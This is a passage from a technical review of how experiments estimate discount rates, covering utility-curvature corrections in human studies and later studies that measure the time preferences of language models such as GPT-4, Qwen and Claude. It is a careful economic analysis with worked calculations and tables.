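Laury and two co-authors found a similar figure in the United States with a different method. They kept the prize constant and varied the chance of winning it at each date. If a chooser is indifferent between a chance p₁ of the prize soon and a chance p₂ of the same prize later, then p₁ × u(prize) equals D × p₂ × u(prize). The utility of the prize cancels, so the discount factor D is p₁/p₂. Their undergraduates discounted at 12.2 percent a year on average. This method requires no estimate of r, but it assumes that people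 weight probabilities at their stated values, as does the related proposal that Frederick and colleagues criticised.

These rates are low compared with the rest of the literature. Matousek, Havranek and Irsova (2021), in *Individual Discount Rates*, collected 927 estimates from 56 studies and found a mean of 80 percent a year and a median of 37 percent. They argue that researchers tend to discard negative or insignificant estimates, which look implausible, while keeping very large ones. Correcting for this lowers the mean to 33 percent with their preferred method and to as little as 15 percent with others. They acknowledge that the pattern could have other causes. For example, many price lists offer only larger sums for waiting, so participants can't reveal a negative rate.

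Matousek and colleagues' analysis does not measure the effect of curvature. They note that assuming linear utility biases the estimates, but they don't mention correction for curvature among the study characteristics they describe recording, such as the delay, the stakes and whether the money was real. Their collection includes the 2008 Danish study and others that corrected for curvature, along with many that did not, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 33 percent and the Danish 10 percent comes from curvature and how much from differences in the people and the questions.

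### Stake size and the shape of the curve

The entrepreneur study gives reason to doubt the power function's assumption that r is the same for small and large sums. In September 2006, Andersen and colleagues (2014) recruited 125 visitors, 55 of whom owned a firm, at a booth at a fair for entrepreneurs in Copenhagen. The prizes were a tenth of the earlier ones, and the sooner payment was 300 kroner instead of 3,000. The researchers pooled the answers with those from four other Danish experiments, for a total of 503 people.

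Under expected utility, r was 0.84 in the first field experiment and about 0.15 at the fair, 0.69 lower. The researchers then fitted a more flexible function, expo-power, which lets relative risk aversion change with the size of the prize. The estimates confirmed that relative risk aversion rises with the stakes.

Some of this could come from background consumption, which the power function in that estimate leaves out. If a researcher set ω to zero, a chooser with r = 0.741 and ω = 118 would appear to have an r of about 0.65 at the full prizes and about 0.37 at a tenth of them. That fall is substantial but smaller than the one the study found. The visitors to the fair may also have differed from the general population in ways unrelated to the stakes.

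In the joint estimates, the utility discount rate was 4.8 percent in the first field experiment, with a standard error of 1.4 points. At the fair it was 22.8 points higher, with a standard error of 5.9, and r was 0.80 lower, which makes utility there almost linear. Correcting for curvature therefore removes most of the money discount rate in the field experiment but very little of it at the fair. The researchers mention the magnitude effect as a possible explanation for the difference, although they also cite a later Danish experiment of their own as evidence against it. The two groups may have answered the dated questions in much the same way, with the gap coming mainly from their lottery answers.

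These joint estimates also allow for people weighting probabilities unevenly. In the first field experiment, this barely affected the estimated curvature. From the lottery answers alone, r was 0.84 without weighting and 0.85 with it. Weighting made a larger difference for firm owners, whose r was virtually the same as other people's without weighting and 0.33 higher with it, although the 0.33 gap was not statistically significant. Firm owners seemed more optimistic about winning the higher prize, so it took a more concave utility function to explain why they were no more willing than others to gamble.

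### Hyperbolic alternatives

The correction for curvature does not require exponential discounting. The hand calculation first gives a one-year discount factor of 0.908 with curvature and 0.799 without it. The choice between an exponential and a hyperbolic discount function matters only when the researcher combines answers from several delays. Andersen and colleagues (2008) report that their main results hold under hyperbolic discounting.

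It is less settled whether people's discount rates fall as the delay grows. The French students were most impatient when the later payment came after two months and least impatient when it came after two years. A function proposed by the economist Drazen Prelec, D(t) = exp(−βt^α), fitted their answers best. Discounting is exponential when α is 1, and the rate falls with the delay when α is below 1. The estimate of α was 0.748, with a standard error of 0.072, which implies that the rate at two years is a little over half the rate at two months. When the researchers allowed for a mixture of hyperbolic and exponential discounting, about 60 percent of the sample discounted hyperbolically and 40 percent exponentially.

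When the sooner sum is fixed, as it was here at €300, concave utility with constant background consumption makes the money discount rate rise with the delay, so it could not have produced this decline. If anything, assuming linear utility would have hidden part of it.

The Danish evidence points more towards constant rates. The 2009 experiment found only modest support for any kind of non-constant discounting. Both that experiment and the entrepreneur study also tested for quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of every delayed payment by an extra factor β, so β = 1 means no extra loss. Andersen and colleagues (2014) estimated β at 0.998, with a standard error of 0.027. Only the fair offered immediate payments, and only to half of the participants, so this result comes from about 60 people.

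### Differences between individuals

An average rate can hide large differences between people. The researchers estimated r and δ for each French student with a hierarchical Bayesian model, which assumes that individual values come from a common distribution. If a student's answers are erratic, the model moves her estimates towards the group average, so a few odd choices don't produce an extreme rate.

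The researchers then sorted 85 of the students into three groups.

| Group | Students | Average r | Average δ | δ if everyone had m = 22.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk seeking | 14 | −0.10 | 19.5% | 25.1% |
| Moderately risk averse | 28 | 0.42 | 16.9% | 14.4% |
| Very risk averse | 43 | 0.79 | 10.8% | 8.6% |

*The last column is an illustrative calculation for €300 against €368.37 a year later, with ω = €12.*

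They concluded that people who seek risk are also less patient. But the last column shows that even if all three groups had made identical choices between dated sums, the correction alone would have produced this ranking, with a wider gap between the first group and the last. Any error in a person's r creates an error in her δ in the opposite direction. The uncorrected data show no such pattern. The correlation between the students' switch points in the lottery lists and their money discount rates was 0.14, which is not statistically different from zero and has the opposite sign.

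The same problem affects comparisons in the entrepreneur study. Firm owners had a utility discount rate 1.7 percentage points below other people's, which the researchers interpret as greater willingness to wait. The difference is significant only at the 10 percent level (p = 0.084), and firm owners also had more concave utility in the same estimates. Danes under 40 also had more concave utility and a lower discount rate than older Danes. Both results are what one would expect if the groups being compared made similar choices between sooner and later sums.

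The 2008 study is an exception, as it found a small positive correlation, with more risk-averse people discounting more. The correction pushes the correlation in the negative direction, so this result is harder to dismiss as an artefact. Researchers comparing the patience of two groups should therefore report each group's money discount rates and r separately, along with the corrected rates, so that readers can see whether the groups differed in their answers to the dated questions or only in their answers to the lotteries.

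## Human evidence on whether lottery choices give the right curvature

The Danish correction, which lowered the estimated discount rate from 25.2 to 10.1 percent, is valid only if the same utility curve applies to people's lottery choices and their choices between dated payments. Other researchers have since measured curvature from choices over time and found utility much closer to linear. If they are right, the lottery-based correction is far too large.

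### The case for a single utility curve

Economists usually combine discounting with risk by adding up discounted utility over time and then averaging over the possible outcomes:

U = E[u(c₀) + u(c₁)/(1 + δ) + u(c₂)/(1 + δ)² + …]

Here E is the probability-weighted average. If a lottery pays out on a single date, discounting multiplies the utility of every prize by the same factor, so a person's lottery choices depend only on u. Her choices between dated payments depend on the same u, so a researcher can use the curvature estimated from her lottery choices to infer her discount rate.

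Economists have relied on this additive form since at least the 1960s. It also suited experimenters because, as Cheung (2019) points out, until recently they had almost no way to measure curvature except from risky choices.

The drawback is that a single number, r, has to describe two attitudes. A concave u makes a person dislike lotteries with unequal prizes and prefer a steady income to an uneven one with the same total. Someone could dislike gambling without minding an uneven income. David Kreps and Evan Porteus, and later Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin, developed models that separate the two attitudes.

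Data on household consumption are also hard to reconcile with the additive form. The intertemporal elasticity of substitution measures people's willingness to move consumption between dates, and it equals 1/r under additive power utility. Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2016), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility and Correlation Aversion*, note that people seem so reluctant to move consumption that the additive form implies implausibly high risk aversion. An elasticity of 0.1, for example, would require an r of 10. Experiments with money show the opposite mismatch, with people more averse to risk than to uneven payments over time.

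### Cheung's experiment

In an ordinary price list, each option pays on one date only, and the answers can't separate curvature from discounting. Cheung instead offered packages that paid something on both dates. His subjects were 122 students at the University of Sydney, and the three main packages were:

| Package | Payment in one week | Payment on the later date |
|---|---|---|
| Front-loaded | $33 | $2 |
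| Balanced | $17 | $20 |
| Back-loaded | $1 | $38 |

A student who chose balanced over front-loaded, or back-loaded over balanced, gave up $16 next week for $18 later. In the first row of each list, the two payment dates were 27 weeks apart, so the 12.5 percent gain amounted to 25.5 percent a year. Each row after that moved the later date three weeks closer, which raised the yearly return, until both payments came on the same day in the last row.

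A student with linear utility sees the same trade in both lists and switches to the later package at the same row. A student with concave utility finds the balanced package more attractive in both lists, so she keeps choosing it for more rows when the alternative is back-loaded and switches to it earlier when the alternative is front-loaded. The difference between her two switch points reveals her curvature, whatever the shape of her discount function.

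Cheung added two intermediate packages, for six lists in all, and one lottery list with the same amounts. The safe lottery paid $17 or $20, and the risky one paid $1 or $38.

If utility were as curved as the lottery choices imply, the dated choices would have shown it clearly. A student with r = 0.5, no background consumption and a yearly discount rate below 70 percent would choose the sooner option 18 times out of 20 in the two lists that compare the balanced package with a more back-loaded one, and never in the two lists that compare it with a more front-loaded one. The median student in the experiment chose the sooner option 13 times in the first pair of lists and 11.5 times in the second. The difference is statistically significant and in the direction of concavity, but very small.

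| Source of the curvature estimate | r | δ |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed linear, all six lists | 0 | 63.9% |
| Choices over time, all six lists | 0.018 | 62.6% |
| Assumed linear, one list | 0 | 62.2% |
| Lotteries and one list, estimated jointly | 0.456 | 6.5% |
| The same, with uneven probability weighting | 0.421 | 10.7% |

*Estimates from Cheung. The single list is front-loaded against back-loaded, the closest to an ordinary price list.*

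A hand calculation shows why joint estimation lowers the rate so much. In the single list, a student gives up $32 next week for $36 later. If her discount rate under linear utility is 62.2 percent a year, she is indifferent when the dates are about 12.7 weeks apart. With r = 0.456, she loses 5.70 units of utility by giving up the $32 and gains 5.78 from the $36, only 1.3 percent more. A discount of 1.3 percent over 12.7 weeks is about 5.6 percent a year, close to the joint estimate.

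Cheung's estimate of r from the lottery choices alone was 0.547. It fell to 0.206 after allowing for uneven probability weighting, so part of the gap between the risk and time estimates may come from how people treat probabilities. However, 0.206 is still more than ten times the estimate from choices over time.

The two measures of curvature were also unrelated across individuals, with a rank correlation of 0.10 (p = 0.31) among the 103 students whose choices varied enough to analyse. The jointly estimated values correctly predicted 68.4 percent of these students' choices over time. Cheung predicted 84.1 percent by assuming linear utility and using the same single list. The joint estimates did worse because they greatly exaggerated the appeal of the balanced package.

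Cheung suggests that the difference arises because people receive only one of a lottery's prizes but all the dated payments in a package they accept. It would therefore be natural to care more about evening out prizes than payments.

However, the size of the time-based correction depends on the model. Pavlo Blavatskyy has argued that the additive form makes little sense when utility is strongly curved. With r = 0.5 and no background consumption, $100 today has a utility of 10, while $50 today and $50 tomorrow have a combined utility of about 14, so a person would gain from having half her money delayed without compensation. His alternative values each payment by how much it adds to the utility of the running total. When Cheung fitted this model to the choices over time, r rose to 0.226 and the discount rate fell to 50.4 percent, making the correction about 13 percentage points instead of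 one. This model fitted the pooled data better than the additive one but predicted individual students' choices slightly worse.

The experiment also offered no yearly return below 25.5 percent, so it could not directly test rates as low as the joint estimates.

### Convex time budgets

Andreoni and Sprenger let people choose how to split money between two dates, a method they call the convex time budget. A person with concave utility will usually want some money on each date, and how her split responds to the interest rate shows how concave her utility is.

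Suppose each dollar she gives up at the sooner date adds P dollars at the later one, and D is her discount factor over the delay. With power utility and no background consumption, she should divide the money so that:

x₂/x₁ = (P × D)^(1/r)

For example, she might be due $20 in 70 days and be able to take some of it now, giving up $1.25 of the later payment for each dollar she takes. With a utility discount rate of 30 percent a year and r = 0.5, she takes $7.51 now and $10.61 later. With r = 0.05, she takes $0.61 now and $19.24 later. When r is close to zero, a small change in P can move nearly all the money from one date to the other.

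Andreoni and Sprenger gave each of 97 students at the University of California, San Diego 45 such budgets, with 100 tokens to divide in each. A later token was usually worth 20 cents and a sooner one between 10 and 20 cents. Every student also received a $5 participation payment on each date, so putting all the tokens on one date did not save a trip to the bank.

The average discount rate was between 25 and 35 percent, depending on the specification. The researchers could reject linear utility, but they found far less curvature than price lists for lotteries usually show. The same students completed price lists for lotteries and for dated payments. Their discount rates from the budgets and the price lists were highly correlated, but their curvature in the budgets was unrelated to their lottery choices.

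About 70 percent of the responses were corner choices, in which a student puts every token on one date. In *Identifying Time Preferences With Experiments*, Harrison, Lau and Rutström (2013) object that the researchers' statistical methods explain the average allocation without accounting for them. Averaging an all-sooner choice with an all-later choice gives a moderate split that nobody chose. Cheung reports that when Harrison and his co-authors applied a different estimator to the same data, they found convex utility, which would reverse the bias.

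The formula above never produces an exact corner when r is positive, because marginal utility is infinite on a date with no money. Adding background consumption, ω, makes corners possible. In the $20 example, a person whose only other money is $5 on each date will leave everything for later if her r is below about 0.11. If she has $100 on each date, she will do so with any r up to about 0.95. A corner choice therefore shows that her utility is nearly linear over the $20 at stake, but the researcher can infer little about r from it without specifying ω.

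Andreoni, Kuhn and Sprenger (2015) argue in *Measuring time preferences: A comparison of experimental methods* that the corner choices are informative. A price list does not let people split the money between dates, so someone who takes it all later may have wanted a split, whereas someone who does so in a convex budget has turned that option down. They gave 64 students both convex budgets and the combination of lottery and time lists, with the same dates and interest rates. The two methods fitted their own data equally well, but the convex-budget estimates were significantly better at predicting choices over time that were not used to fit them. The researchers attribute this to the near-linear utility in those estimates.

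The method has also produced near-linear utility outside the laboratory, though less convincingly. In *Are impatient farmers more risk-averse?*, Clot, Stanton and Willinger (2017) offered Ugandan farmers a choice between all the money sooner, all of it later and an equal split. The median r was about 0.05 among the 203 farmers whose choices allowed an estimate. But nearly 89 percent of the sample had negative discount rates, which the researchers think may reflect farmers using the experiment to force themselves to save. If so, the farmers' choices may not reveal much about their utility curve either.

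### Aversion to correlated outcomes

The team that made the Danish correction has also found evidence against the additive form. For example, two lotteries might each pay 3,850 or 100 kroner on each of two dates. In the mixed lottery, a coin toss decides which date has the large payment and which has the small one. In the all-or-nothing lottery, the toss decides whether both payments are large or both are small.

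On each date, both lotteries give an even chance of 3,850 or 100 kroner. The additive formula adds up the expected utilities of the two dates, so it gives both lotteries the same value for any r and δ. Someone who prefers the mixed lottery is correlation averse, because she would rather be sure of one large payment than risk getting none.

To allow for this, Andersen and colleagues (2016) apply a second power function to the discounted total before averaging over outcomes:

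U = E[(D₁ × u(x₁) + D₂ × u(x₂))^(1−η)]/(1 − η)

When η is zero, this reduces to the additive form. A positive η means correlation aversion. Even with linear u and no discounting, a person with η = 0.32 would value the all-or-nothing lottery at about 3,130 kroner in total and the mixed one at 3,950.

The researchers gave the 413 Danes in their 2009 experiment 40 choices of this type, along with the usual lottery and time questions. They estimated η at 0.32, with a standard error of 0.044, which clearly rejects the additive form. They also estimated r at 0.35 and δ at 11.4 percent. With η fixed at zero, r rose to 0.55 and δ fell to 7.7 percent.

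For a lottery paid on one date, the two powers multiply, so choices depend on x^((1−r)(1−η)). With r = 0.35 and η = 0.32, the exponent is 0.65 × 0.68, or about 0.44, so a researcher who assumes the additive form will report an r of about 0.56. Choices between sure payments depend only on the true r. A δ of 11.4 percent with r = 0.35 implies a money discount rate of 18.1 percent. Correcting that rate with r = 0.56 instead gives a δ of 7.6 percent, almost exactly what the researchers found when they forced η to be zero.

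In these data, the lottery-based correction is therefore almost four percentage points too large, although a substantial correction is still needed. Correlation aversion could also explain Cheung's results, since a chooser with r = 0.018 and η = 0.54 would show an r of about 0.55 in lotteries while treating dated payments almost linearly.

However, the Danish r of 0.35 measures curvature over time only indirectly. Apart from test questions with an obviously better answer, nobody in the experiment chose between packages of guaranteed payments on two dates, so the estimate depends on the form of the second function. When the researchers used a more flexible form for that function, the implied r was about 0.93 and δ was 1.3 percent.

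### The objection from borrowing and saving

Another objection is that choices between dated payments may reveal neither curvature nor patience. Suppose a person can save at 2 percent and borrow at 15 percent. If someone offers her $100 now or $120 in a year, she should take the $120 even if she wants money immediately, because she can borrow $104 now and repay it from the later payment. If the later sum is only $101, she should take the $100 even if she prefers to wait, because she can save it and have $102 in a year. Her preferences should affect her choice only when the experiment's interest rate lies between her saving and borrowing rates.

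If everyone reasoned this way, measured discount rates would cluster around market rates. In a convex budget, people would put all their money on whichever date had the higher market value, so their utility would look linear even if their utility from consumption was strongly curved. Some economists, including Andreoni and Sprenger in later work, have read the near-linear results as a sign of such arbitrage. The lottery-based correction would also fail, because the dated choices would contain no information about δ. A language model that answered by computing compound interest would create the same problem, even though it has no money to invest.

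Most subjects do not seem to arbitrage against outside interest rates, since inferred discount rates are usually far above market rates. In Cheung's experiment, with returns of at least 25.5 percent on offer, students who could borrow more cheaply elsewhere should always have chosen the later package. Only 15 of the 122 did. Andreoni and Sprenger cite an experiment by Coller and Williams in which telling people about outside interest rates and how to exploit them made them only slightly more patient. They also cite a study in which credit constraints, taken from credit reports, were generally unrelated to price-list choices. According to Cheung, the convex-budget experiment in *Arbitrage Or Narrow Bracketing?* (2018), which was designed to test for arbitrage, found little support for it.

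Cheung also notes that his student subjects were clearly risk averse over prizes of at most $38, which suggests that they considered the prizes separately from their other wealth. He sees no obvious reason why they would treat dated payments differently. This makes full arbitrage unlikely for most subjects, but a minority may still use market rates, especially when the sums are large enough to be worth the effort.

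### The size of the correction

Researchers on both sides agree that assuming linear utility biases the discount rate upward if utility over time is concave, but they disagree about how concave it is. The table applies several of the estimates to a money discount rate of 20 percent.

| Source of the curvature estimate | r | δ if m = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Choices over time, Sydney students | 0.018 | 19.6% |
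| Convex budgets, Ugandan farmers | 0.05 | 18.9% |
| Danish adults, allowing for correlation aversion | 0.35 | 12.6% |
| Lotteries, Sydney students | 0.547 | 8.6% |

*Illustrative calculations with ω = 0, which is also what the researchers assumed when estimating r.*

In his 2024 overview, Cheung concludes that a lottery-based measure overcorrects, but he also calls the question controversial and says that no method of measuring time preference is a gold standard. A researcher who has only lottery choices can still bound δ by assuming that utility over time is concave, but no more concave than utility in lotteries. With the Sydney students' lottery curvature and a money discount rate of 20 percent, the utility discount rate would then lie between 8.6 and 20 percent.

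## Experiments that offer language models sooner or later rewards

Published discount rates for language models range from under 4 percent a year to well over 100 percent. The researchers who computed them usually assumed linear utility, so the figures are money discount rates. They could not check that assumption using choices between single dated sums. They also disagree about whether models are more or less patient than people.

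### Survey answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models that are now long out of date, to choose between 1,000 tokens in one month and a larger number later. The tokens were an imaginary currency, which let the researchers ask the same question in 22 languages. The prompt told the model to assume it was a survey participant paid in tokens, and to answer only with the number of an option. Because the models sometimes replied that they had no preferences, Goli and Singh inserted a reply they had written themselves, in which the model agreed to take part. The sooner option came first in half of the questions.

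The later payment came between one month and three years after the sooner one. It included interest at one of seven yearly rates from 5 to 200 percent, so for a one-year gap it ranged from 1,050 to 3,000 tokens. With nine gaps, seven interest rates and 22 languages, there were 1,386 different questions. GPT-3.5 answered each one 100 times, and GPT-4, which cost about 30 times as much to run, answered each one 10 times.

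GPT-3.5 chose the later payment 22 percent of the time, and this share barely changed between the lowest interest rate and the highest. Among questions with the same language and delay, an extra 1,000 tokens raised the chance of a "later" answer by 0.1 percentage points, which is not statistically different from zero.

A curvature correction can't recover a discount rate from these answers, because it starts from the amount of money that makes up for a delay, and for GPT-3.5 no amount did. Utility so concave that extra tokens are worth nothing would produce the same pattern, but GPT-3.5 chose the larger payment 74 percent of the time when both came on the same date, which suggests that it did value the extra tokens. Goli and Singh call its preferences lexicographic, meaning that it compares the dates first and considers the amounts only if the dates are the same. This is only approximately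 true, because a strictly lexicographic chooser would never take the later payment, as GPT-3.5 sometimes did.

GPT-4 chose the later payment even less often, 16 percent of the time, but it chose it more often when the interest rate was higher, so the researchers could fit a discount rate. They set the value of a reward of x tokens d months away at x/(1 + δ)^(d/12). They call δ the discount rate, but the formula discounts the number of tokens rather than their utility, so δ is a money discount rate, m.

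| Questions put to GPT-4 | Estimated m |
|---|---|
| Tokens, 10 languages with weak future marking | 171.5–194.8% |
| Tokens, 12 languages with strong future marking | 194.8–221.0% |
| Tokens, weak future marking, reasoning first | 120.6–136.7% |
| Tokens, strong future marking, reasoning first | 130.1–147.0% |
| Dollars, in English | 118.8% |
| Danish kroner, in Danish | 128.7% |

*Estimates from Goli and Singh. Ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.*

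German has weak future marking, because a speaker can say "I go to the cinema tomorrow" without a future tense. Earlier research found that speakers of such languages save and plan more, and Goli and Singh take the difference in GPT-4's rates as a sign that the model picks up this pattern. However, a very small difference in curvature would produce the same difference in rates. If GPT-4 had linear utility in the first group of languages and an r of about 0.07 in the second, the utility discount rate would be the same in both.

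Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step before choosing lowered its discount rate by about 30 percent, a much larger difference than the one between the language groups. In its explanations, GPT-4 often mentioned risk and uncertainty, and more so as the delay grew. Doubt about whether a payment will arrive also raises the money discount rate, but correcting for r would not remove this effect from the estimate because it is unrelated to curvature.

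### Why random error does not reveal curvature

When answers contain no random error, many combinations of r and δ predict the same choices between dated sums. GPT-4's answers do contain random error, but under the choice rule that Goli and Singh used, the pattern of errors does not show which combination is right.

Their rule has the same form as Holt and Laury's rule for lotteries. If V_S and V_L are the discounted values of the sooner and later options, then:

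P(later) = V_L^(1/μ) / [V_S^(1/μ) + V_L^(1/μ)]

Suppose that the chooser really has power utility, no background consumption, a utility discount rate δ and a noise parameter μ. For an option that pays x after t years, the term in the choice rule is:

[x^(1−r) / (1 + δ)^t]^(1/μ)

Moving the exponent 1 − r outside the brackets gives:

[x / (1 + δ)^(t/(1−r))]^((1−r)/μ)

But this is exactly the term for a chooser with linear utility whose money discount rate m and noise parameter μₘ are:

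1 + m = (1 + δ)^(1/(1−r)) and μₘ = μ/(1 − r)

The first equation is the conversion formula solved for m. Both choosers have the same term for every option, so they give every answer with the same probability. Any set of answers therefore has the same likelihood for both, and maximum likelihood estimation gives no reason to prefer one value of r to another.

For example, two different choosers can be equally likely to pick 1,500 tokens over 1,000 tokens when the smaller payment comes in one month and the larger one a year after that. A chooser with linear utility, m = 100 percent and μₘ = 0.2 values the later payment at 750 tokens, or 0.75 times the sooner one. Raising that ratio to the power of 1/μₘ = 5 gives 0.237, which means she chooses the later payment 19.2 percent of the time. A chooser with r = 0.5, δ = 41.4 percent and μ = 0.1 assigns a utility of 31.6 to the sooner payment and a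 discounted utility of 27.4 to the later one. Their ratio is 0.866, and raising it to the power of 1/μ = 10 also gives 0.237, so she chooses the later payment equally often.

Writing the rule in terms of odds shows what is missing:

ln[P(later)/P(sooner)] = [(1 − r)/μ] × ln(x₂/x₁) − [ln(1 + δ)/μ] × t

Here t is the time between the payments. From the answers, a researcher can estimate how fast the odds of "later" rise with the ratio of the amounts and how fast they fall with the delay. These two estimates aren't enough to determine the three unknowns. Dividing the second estimate by the first gives ln(1 + δ)/(1 − r), which equals ln(1 + m), so the researcher can estimate m but not r or δ.

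Assuming linear utility also makes a language model with concave utility look more erratic than it is. At r = 0.5, the estimated noise parameter is twice the true one. Two models with different noise estimates may therefore differ in curvature rather than in how consistently they choose.

Other choice rules can give an estimate of r, but only with an assumption about errors. One common rule makes the log odds proportional to the difference between the two discounted utilities, not to the logarithm of their ratio. Suppose a model chooses the later sum 60 percent of the time, and the researcher then multiplies both sums by ten. Under this rule, the share rises to 98 percent if utility is linear and to 78 percent if r is 0.5. This inference requires errors to stay the same size in units of utility. If they grow with the stakes, a model with linear utility will appear to have concave utility.

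### Advice about a user's money

Newer models discount much less when they choose on someone else's behalf. In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) told 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025 that they were choosing for a user between $100 now and a larger sum later. The researchers also asked for the reasoning behind each choice. They put each question to each model 20 times and reversed the options in half of the repetitions.

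| Delay | Later sums offered | Highest yearly rate on offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $100.10 to $105 | 80% |
| 6 months | $100.50 to $115 | 32% |
| 1 year | $101 to $120 | 20% |
| 5 years | $111 to $250 | 20% |

*The last column is calculated from the sums, with yearly compounding.*

For each model, Fish and colleagues looked for the fixed interest rate that best predicted the recorded shares of "later" answers. They also computed a reliability score, which is 1 if the model's answers match that rate's predictions perfectly and falls as the gap widens.

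The implied rates ranged from 3.8 percent for GPT-5 mini to 11.4 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 14 of the 16 were at or below 7.5 percent. Reliability was at least 0.80 for every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro, and reached 0.98 for GPT-5. In a further test with six models, the researchers gave the user one of 36 names. Differences between models explained 97.9 percent of the variation in the rates, and the names had no significant effect. This is good evidence that the rates are stable under small changes to the prompt, although the test changed only the user's name.

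The gap between GPT-4's 118.8 percent and these figures does not establish a trend towards patience, because the role in the prompt and the amounts differ as well as the models. GPT-4's rate would also have been higher than the one-year and five-year questions could measure.

Fish and colleagues call their result an implied interest rate, an accurate name for a money discount rate. The size of any curvature correction depends on what the model assumes about the user, because the relevant utility is the user's. With a money discount rate of 5 percent at a one-year delay and r = 0.5, the utility discount rate is 2.5 percent if the user has no other money. If she has $1,000 to spend at each date, it is 4.9 percent, and the correction hardly matters. The prompt does not mention the user's finances. In one answer, Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose $100 now over $105 in a month, and wrote that it did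 so without knowing how much of a financial cushion the user had.

The implied discount rates also varied with the delay, and curvature mostly fails to explain the pattern. For 14 of the 16 models, the rate was higher at one month than at one year. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the largest drop, from 24.8 to 12.0 percent. Because the sooner sum was always $100, concave utility with constant background consumption would instead make the rate rise with the delay.

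A small fixed cost of waiting better explains this drop. Over one month, a yearly rate of 24.8 percent requires about $2 extra, and a rate of 12 percent about $1. A model that required one more dollar for the user's trouble would therefore show roughly the same drop, whatever its r. Fish and colleagues suggest something similar, and Gemini's explanation mentioned the mental load of keeping track of a future payment.

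The implied rate rose between one year and five years for 12 of the 16 models. Concave utility predicts a rise, but a tiny one. With r = 0.5 and $100 of background consumption, a money discount rate of 5.7 percent at one year would rise to 5.8 percent at five years, whereas Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 5.7 to 9.0 percent. The models may have treated a promise five years away as less certain, or assumed that money invested for longer earns more.

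### Preference, calculation or imitation

In another test from the same experiment, the prompt stated the interest rate the user wanted the model to apply, from 1 to 20 percent. The later sums were close to the switch point for that rate, so a rough guess would often have been wrong. Each of the 15 models given this test chose correctly at least 94 percent of the time.

These models can discount dollars at a given rate, and when the prompt gives no rate, they may supply their own. That would explain why so many of the implied rates are close to ordinary returns on savings and investments. It would also be the language-model version of the arbitrage problem in human experiments. A model that calculates present values treats twice the money as worth twice as much, so linear utility describes its calculation exactly. But the resulting m is the return the model assumes the user could earn, and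 doesn't measure how the model values later utility.

In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a price list with eight rows. Each row offered a choice between a payment in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The sooner payment fell from 20 cents in the first row to 13 cents in the last. Each model had to return the number of the first row in which it would choose to wait, and the researchers then asked it to explain its answer.

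Grok was the only model to justify its answer with an interest or discount rate. It switched in the second row, where waiting three more weeks turns 19 cents into 20. Gemini and Qwen models often declined to choose or replied that they could not express preferences. A model that appears to be one of DeepSeek's switched in the seventh row. When the researchers asked how it knew, it replied that it had no preferences or use for money, and that its answer came from "a model of common human decision-making".

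If the model imitates people when it chooses between sooner and later rewards, the discount rate computed from its answer reflects its estimate of what people would choose, and so already includes the effect of any curvature in their utility. Correcting the rate would then require the curvature that the model attributes to people. Its answers to lottery questions would reveal that curvature only if it imitated people in those answers too.

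However, a model's account of its own answer is weak evidence. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to choose between $14 today and $280 in 19 days. In one recorded case, it wrote that it would prefer the $14, gave a reason, and then answered "later". Models can also imitate people inaccurately. Heroin patients discount about twice as steeply as other people, but when the researchers told the larger Qwen3-8B to answer as a heroin patient and explain its reasoning, it chose to wait in 22 of 27 questions, often saying that patience would help with recovery.

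Mazyaki and colleagues convert the switching rows into discount factors between 0.62 and 0.95. The highest value matches 19 cents against 20, so the factors appear to cover the three weeks between the payments and to treat a cent's value as constant. The steps in the list are very large when converted to yearly rates. Anyone with a money discount rate above zero and below about 143 percent switches in the second row, so GPT-4 in the dollar experiment and every model in *EconEvals* should give the same answer as Grok. A switch in the seventh row implies a rate between roughly 14,500 and 48,000 percent. Even at r = 0.5, the utility discount rate would be over 1,000 percent. The switch is much more likely to reflect reasoning about whole cents than this much impatience.

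The study mainly tested whether instructions could change the models' answers. The researchers told each model to be either future-oriented or present-oriented, and only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini shifted their answers across most of the possible range. GPT-4o sometimes discounted more when told to think about the future. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer in every trial, while GPT-4o and a small Llama model gave scattered answers. The researchers found that the unvarying answers did not respond to anything else in the prompt either, so they may not reflect a firm preference.

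### Switch points that depend on the method

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave language models a 27-item questionnaire that Kirby and colleagues had given to people. Typical items offer a choice between $31 today and $85 in a week, or between $20 today and $55 in a week. The answers yield a hyperbolic discount rate k, measured here per day. The formula again uses dollar amounts in place of their utility.

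Without a persona, Qwen3-4B had a k of 0.0025, while Qwen3-8B, a Gemini model and a Claude model each had a k of 0.0016. These three models probably share a value because the 27 questions measure k only coarsely. The control group in the human study had a k of 0.013, five to eight times as high as the models' values.

The researchers then tried to find each model's switch point directly. For each item, they kept the immediate sum and the delay fixed and searched up to 20 times the immediate sum for the later sum at which the model's answer changed.

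| Model and method | k per day | Items with a switch point |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, questionnaire | 0.0025 | – |
| Qwen3-4B, search | 0.018 | 26 of 27 |
| Qwen3-4B, search, reasoning first | 0.037 | 10 of 27 |
| Qwen3-8B, questionnaire | 0.0016 | – |
| Qwen3-8B, search | 0.057 | 8 of 27 |
| Qwen3-8B, search, reasoning first | 0.046 | 12 of 27 |

*Estimates from Rios-Sialer and colleagues. The search values are medians over the items that had a switch point.*

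All four medians are above the human figure of 0.013. Qwen3-4B therefore seems five times as patient as people on the questionnaire but less patient in the search. The search results are not directly comparable with the human figure, because the medians leave out items without a switch point and the human figure comes only from the questionnaire. For Qwen3-8B, the two methods' estimates of k differ by a factor of 36, whereas a curvature correction with r = 0.5 would reduce k by a little more than half at most of these delays. For these two models, the choice of method affects k far more than the assumption of linear utility does.

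Some individual answers are also hard to reconcile with any plausible utility curve. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-4B took $31 today over $620 in a week, and gave inflation as one of its reasons. At r = 0.5, 20 times the money has about 4.5 times the utility, so the model would have to discount the later reward by more than three quarters in seven days. At r = 0.9, it would still have to discount it by more than a quarter.

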